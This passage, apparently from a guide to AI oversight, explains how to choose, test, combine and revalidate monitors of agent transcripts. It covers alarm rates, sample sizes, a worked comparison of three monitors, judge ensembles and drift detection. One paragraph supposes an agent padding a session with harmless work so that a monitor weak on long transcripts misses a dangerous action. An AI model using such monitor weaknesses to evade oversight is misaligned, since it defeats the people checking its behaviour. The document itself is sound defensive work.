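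This problem is easy to miss in published tests because they contain so many bad cases. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector on agent runs of which 87% had failed, and nearly all of the detector's alarms were correct. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, only 25% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The paper recommends setting the alarm threshold based on how many alarms staff can handle.

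How often a monitor's alarms are correct also depends on the kind of harmless runs in the deployment. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained would be right in 11.7% of its alarms if all the harmless runs were ordinary, but in only 3.9% if they were all designed to be hard to tell from attacks.

A threshold set on a benchmark may fail in deployment. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model and the same decision rule, AlignmentCheck flagged 3.8% of the harmless runs on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift, where more than a quarter of the harmless runs were the difficult kind. The laboratory should set thresholds on its own recent traffic, which it doesn't have to label first if misbehaviour is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic flags between 0.9% and 1% of the harmless transcripts.

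Measuring a monitor's false-alarm rate takes a lot of clean transcripts. If a monitor flags 3 of 300, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If it flags 20 of 2,000, the range is 0.6% to 1.5%. Scores from 1 to 10 can also be too coarse, because the false-alarm rate may jump from 0.5% to 2% between neighbouring thresholds. Apollo Research notes that averaging several models' scores gives fractions, which allow finer thresholds.

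A monitor that runs many times during a session needs a limit on false alarms per session. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a leak detector had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call. It raised at least one flag in 59% of sessions, below the 69% expected if flags were independent, because the flags clustered. Stopping the agent at every flag would still have interrupted most sessions.

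### How many bad cases the test needs

Kotawala's formula gives the approximate number of bad transcripts needed to separate two monitors. A slightly more exact version, due to Connor, is

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²,

where δ is again the gap in detection rate and d the share of bad cases on which the monitors disagree, at 5% significance and 80% power (the chance of detecting the gap). To tell 90% detection from 95% when the monitors disagree on 9% of cases, the laboratory needs about 280 bad cases. The formula in Kotawala gives 275.

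Nobody knows d before the test, but the two detection rates limit it. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, gives bounds that put d between 5% and 14% in this example. It is 5% if the better monitor catches everything the other one catches, and 14% if their misses are unrelated. The test would then need between about 155 and 440 bad cases. A pilot with 100 cases would narrow the range.

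Comparing three candidates means making three comparisons, each of which could produce a false winner. Dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the number of bad cases needed from 280 to about 375. Cases made from the same transcript also provide less information than independent ones. If the laboratory makes ten bad cases from each of 28 sessions, and the differences between monitors correlate at 0.2 within a session, the 280 cases provide only about as much information as 100 independent ones.

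Small differences between monitors are rarely worth trying to measure. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that its 400 paired items could detect differences of about four to five points, but not smaller ones. If two monitors remain closer than that, the laboratory can choose the cheaper or faster one.

### A worked example

A laboratory plans to monitor coding agents whose sessions usually stay below 100,000 tokens. It tests three candidate monitors in this setup and in three variants: a reworded prompt, sessions of 400,000 tokens, and agents with unfamiliar tools. The table gives invented detection rates, in percent, at a false-alarm rate of 1% in every setup.

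| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment framing | 94 | 90 | 84 |
| Reworded prompt | 90 | 91 | 83 |
| Long sessions | 58 | 70 | 78 |
| Unfamiliar tools | 82 | 89 | 83 |
| Average | 81 | 85 | 82 |
| Worst case | 58 | 70 | 78 |

Monitor A scores highest in the deployment framing, B has the highest average across framings, and C has the highest worst-case score. A and B disagree on 9% of the 280 bad transcripts in the deployment framing, so A's four-point lead over B there is about 2.3 standard errors and is probably not due to chance.

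The plain average is a poor guide because it gives every framing equal weight. The laboratory should weight each framing by how often it expects to meet it. Suppose that a share q of sessions are long and the rest match the deployment framing. A catches more than B if

94(1 − q) + 58q > 90(1 − q) + 70q,

which is true when q is below 25%. B is the best of the three between 25% and about 43%, and C is best above that. If the laboratory is confident that long sessions will stay rare, it should choose A by expected performance.

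Choosing the monitor with the best worst-case performance is better if the agent might misbehave deliberately. An agent that knew about A's weakness could pad its session with harmless work before doing something dangerous, so the past frequency of long sessions would be a poor guide to the risk. C would limit the damage. But if no such agent exists, the laboratory would have accepted a detection rate ten points lower than A's in ordinary sessions without needing the protection.

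The laboratory can sometimes avoid choosing a single monitor. It knows how long a session is before the monitor reads it, so it could use A for ordinary sessions and C for long ones. If a quarter of sessions are long, this combination catches 90% of bad transcripts, compared with 85% for either A or B alone.

These comparisons assume that the laboratory resets the threshold for each framing. It can do so after rewording the prompt, but it may not notice that the agents have started using unfamiliar tools. For variants it might not notice, the laboratory should also test the monitor at the original threshold and report how the detection and false-alarm rates change.

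The laboratory should write down its rule for choosing a monitor before it sees the results. Each of the three monitors in the table wins under some rule, so anyone who chose the rule afterwards could justify any of them.

### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

Norman and colleagues propose a shorter set of checks for judges, the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. They designed it for judges that compare two answers, so several steps need a counterpart for monitors. The last column lists suggested counterparts.

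| Step | What the protocol requires | Counterpart for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for chance | Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure, alongside raw agreement | Report detection and false-alarm rates, which do not depend on the mix of cases |
| Swap positions | Show each pair in both orders and measure position bias | Move the bad action to the start, middle and end of the transcript |
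| Repeat | Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, without stored answers | Do the same with the deployment settings |
| Use two benchmarks | Include one based on preference and one based on correctness | Include inserted failures and real incidents |
| Look for consistent bias | If test–retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | Check which kinds of failure the monitor misses every time |

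The protocol takes little effort, and it would have caught the two consistent but biased judges in the study by Norman and colleagues. But its limit on bias is lenient. DeepSeek V3.2's position bias of 0.094 is just within the limit, yet it means that answers in one position won about 59% of the time. The protocol also sets no minimum for kappa, so a judge can complete every step and still be too inaccurate to use.

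The protocol omits three things that are important for monitors. It does not vary the length of the input, so it could not have revealed the failures on long transcripts. It does not test localization, which rollback requires. It has no alarm budget, so a monitor could pass and then raise ten times as many alarms as the staff can review. A laboratory could use the protocol to shorten its list of candidates, but the final choice requires the fuller procedure.

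### Combining monitors

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several models. Apollo Research averaged models' severity scores and found that combining models from different developers worked better than using any single model. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a Spearman's rho of 0.90 with the reference scores. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and then adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The best mean absolute error fell from 0.90 for one model to 0.82 for three.

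These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Apollo Research acknowledges that it selected the best ensembles on the same data it used to score them. The reference scores also came from several models working together, so an average of several models might resemble them more closely without being more accurate.

On *PRIMEAPE*, by contrast, a majority vote among the five best judges scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.4. Votes among nine and twelve judges did worse, at 46.5 and 45.7. The best five shared many errors. They were wrong on 38% of comparisons overall, but when one of them was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time.

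Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth only 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 votes, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

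Whether an ensemble helps depends on how similar its members' errors are and how equal their abilities are. Suppose the better of two judges has errors with standard deviation σ, the other has errors r times as large, and the errors correlate at ρ. If neither judge is biased, the average of their scores has an error variance of

σ²(1 + r² + 2ρr) / 4.

This is smaller than σ² only if r² + 2ρr is below 3. With a correlation of 0.4, the second judge helps if its errors are less than 1.38 times as large as the first judge's. With a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 1.11. Apollo Research found correlations as high as 0.78 within a model family.

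Averaging should therefore help when the judges are about equally good and their errors differ, as with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It can also cancel biases if one judge is harsh and another lenient, which rerunning one judge cannot do because its bias stays the same. A majority vote is unlikely to beat the best judge when that judge is clearly better than the rest, or when most of the judges make the same mistake. Voting also discards how confident each judge was.

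A laboratory may prefer to raise an alarm if any monitor in a group does. Suppose two monitors each detect 80% of bad transcripts, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Together, their false alarm rate is at most 1%. They detect 96% of bad transcripts if their misses are unrelated, but only 85% if the second monitor misses three-quarters of what the first misses. A single monitor might also reach 85% if its threshold were lowered until its false alarm rate was 1%.

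The comparison should therefore include ensembles, chosen on the tuning transcripts and held to the same false-alarm rate as the other candidates. It should also include cost. Apollo Research's three-model ensemble cost $0.89 per transcript, about twice as much as Opus 4.8 alone, but a pair of cheap models cost $0.044.

### Revalidation

A test result applies to one model version and one prompt. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at ICLR 2026, gives an extreme example of how much changing the prompt can matter. ChatGPT scored the same eight Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge's prompt. The mean score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The judge marked all eight outputs as lacking the required structure under the first version, and none under the other two.

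Eight outputs and one judge are too few to show how common such jumps are, but a plot of these scores over time would have shown a large improvement in a system that had not changed. The paper advises keeping the versions of the judge and its prompt fixed, and never pooling scores from different versions. Its presentation also recommends testing a new prompt on limited traffic first, with criteria set in advance for going back to the old one.

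A provider may also change a model without notice. To guard against this, *MOSS* (2026), a system that monitors search and recommendation services, logs the judge's identity, its average score and its alarm rate after every run. A sudden change in the alarm rate is a useful warning, but either the judge or the monitored system could have caused it.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-labelled cases to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in what it scores. The current judge regularly rescores these cases, mixed in with its normal work. Because the cases never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

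Li's test can run continuously. Let g be the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let q be the average gap at the start. A running total W begins at 1, and after each rescored case the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is a positive number chosen using only earlier cases. If the judge has not changed, this factor averages 1, so W has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The total grows if the judge becomes harsher, and a second total with the sign reversed catches a judge that becomes more lenient. With two totals and an overall false-alarm probability of 5%, the test raises an alarm when either total reaches 40.

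When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. Li's judges rated chatbot answers and summaries, so detection may be faster or slower for monitors of agents.

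The fixed cases come from the old agent, so they cannot show that a monitor has become worse at reading a new agent's transcripts. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that every judge they tested lost some accuracy on questions it had not seen in training. Abbasi and colleagues also found that resetting a detector's threshold on new traffic can bring the number of alarms back to a manageable level but does not restore the detector's ability to tell good from bad.

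The work needed therefore depends on what changed. If the monitor's model or prompt changes, the laboratory can reuse its test cases, but it has to reset the threshold and should also retest the runner-up. If the agent, its tools or the typical session length changes, the laboratory needs new transcripts with new insertions. If only the alarm budget changes, it can recalculate the detection rates from the saved scores, and may find that a different monitor is now best.
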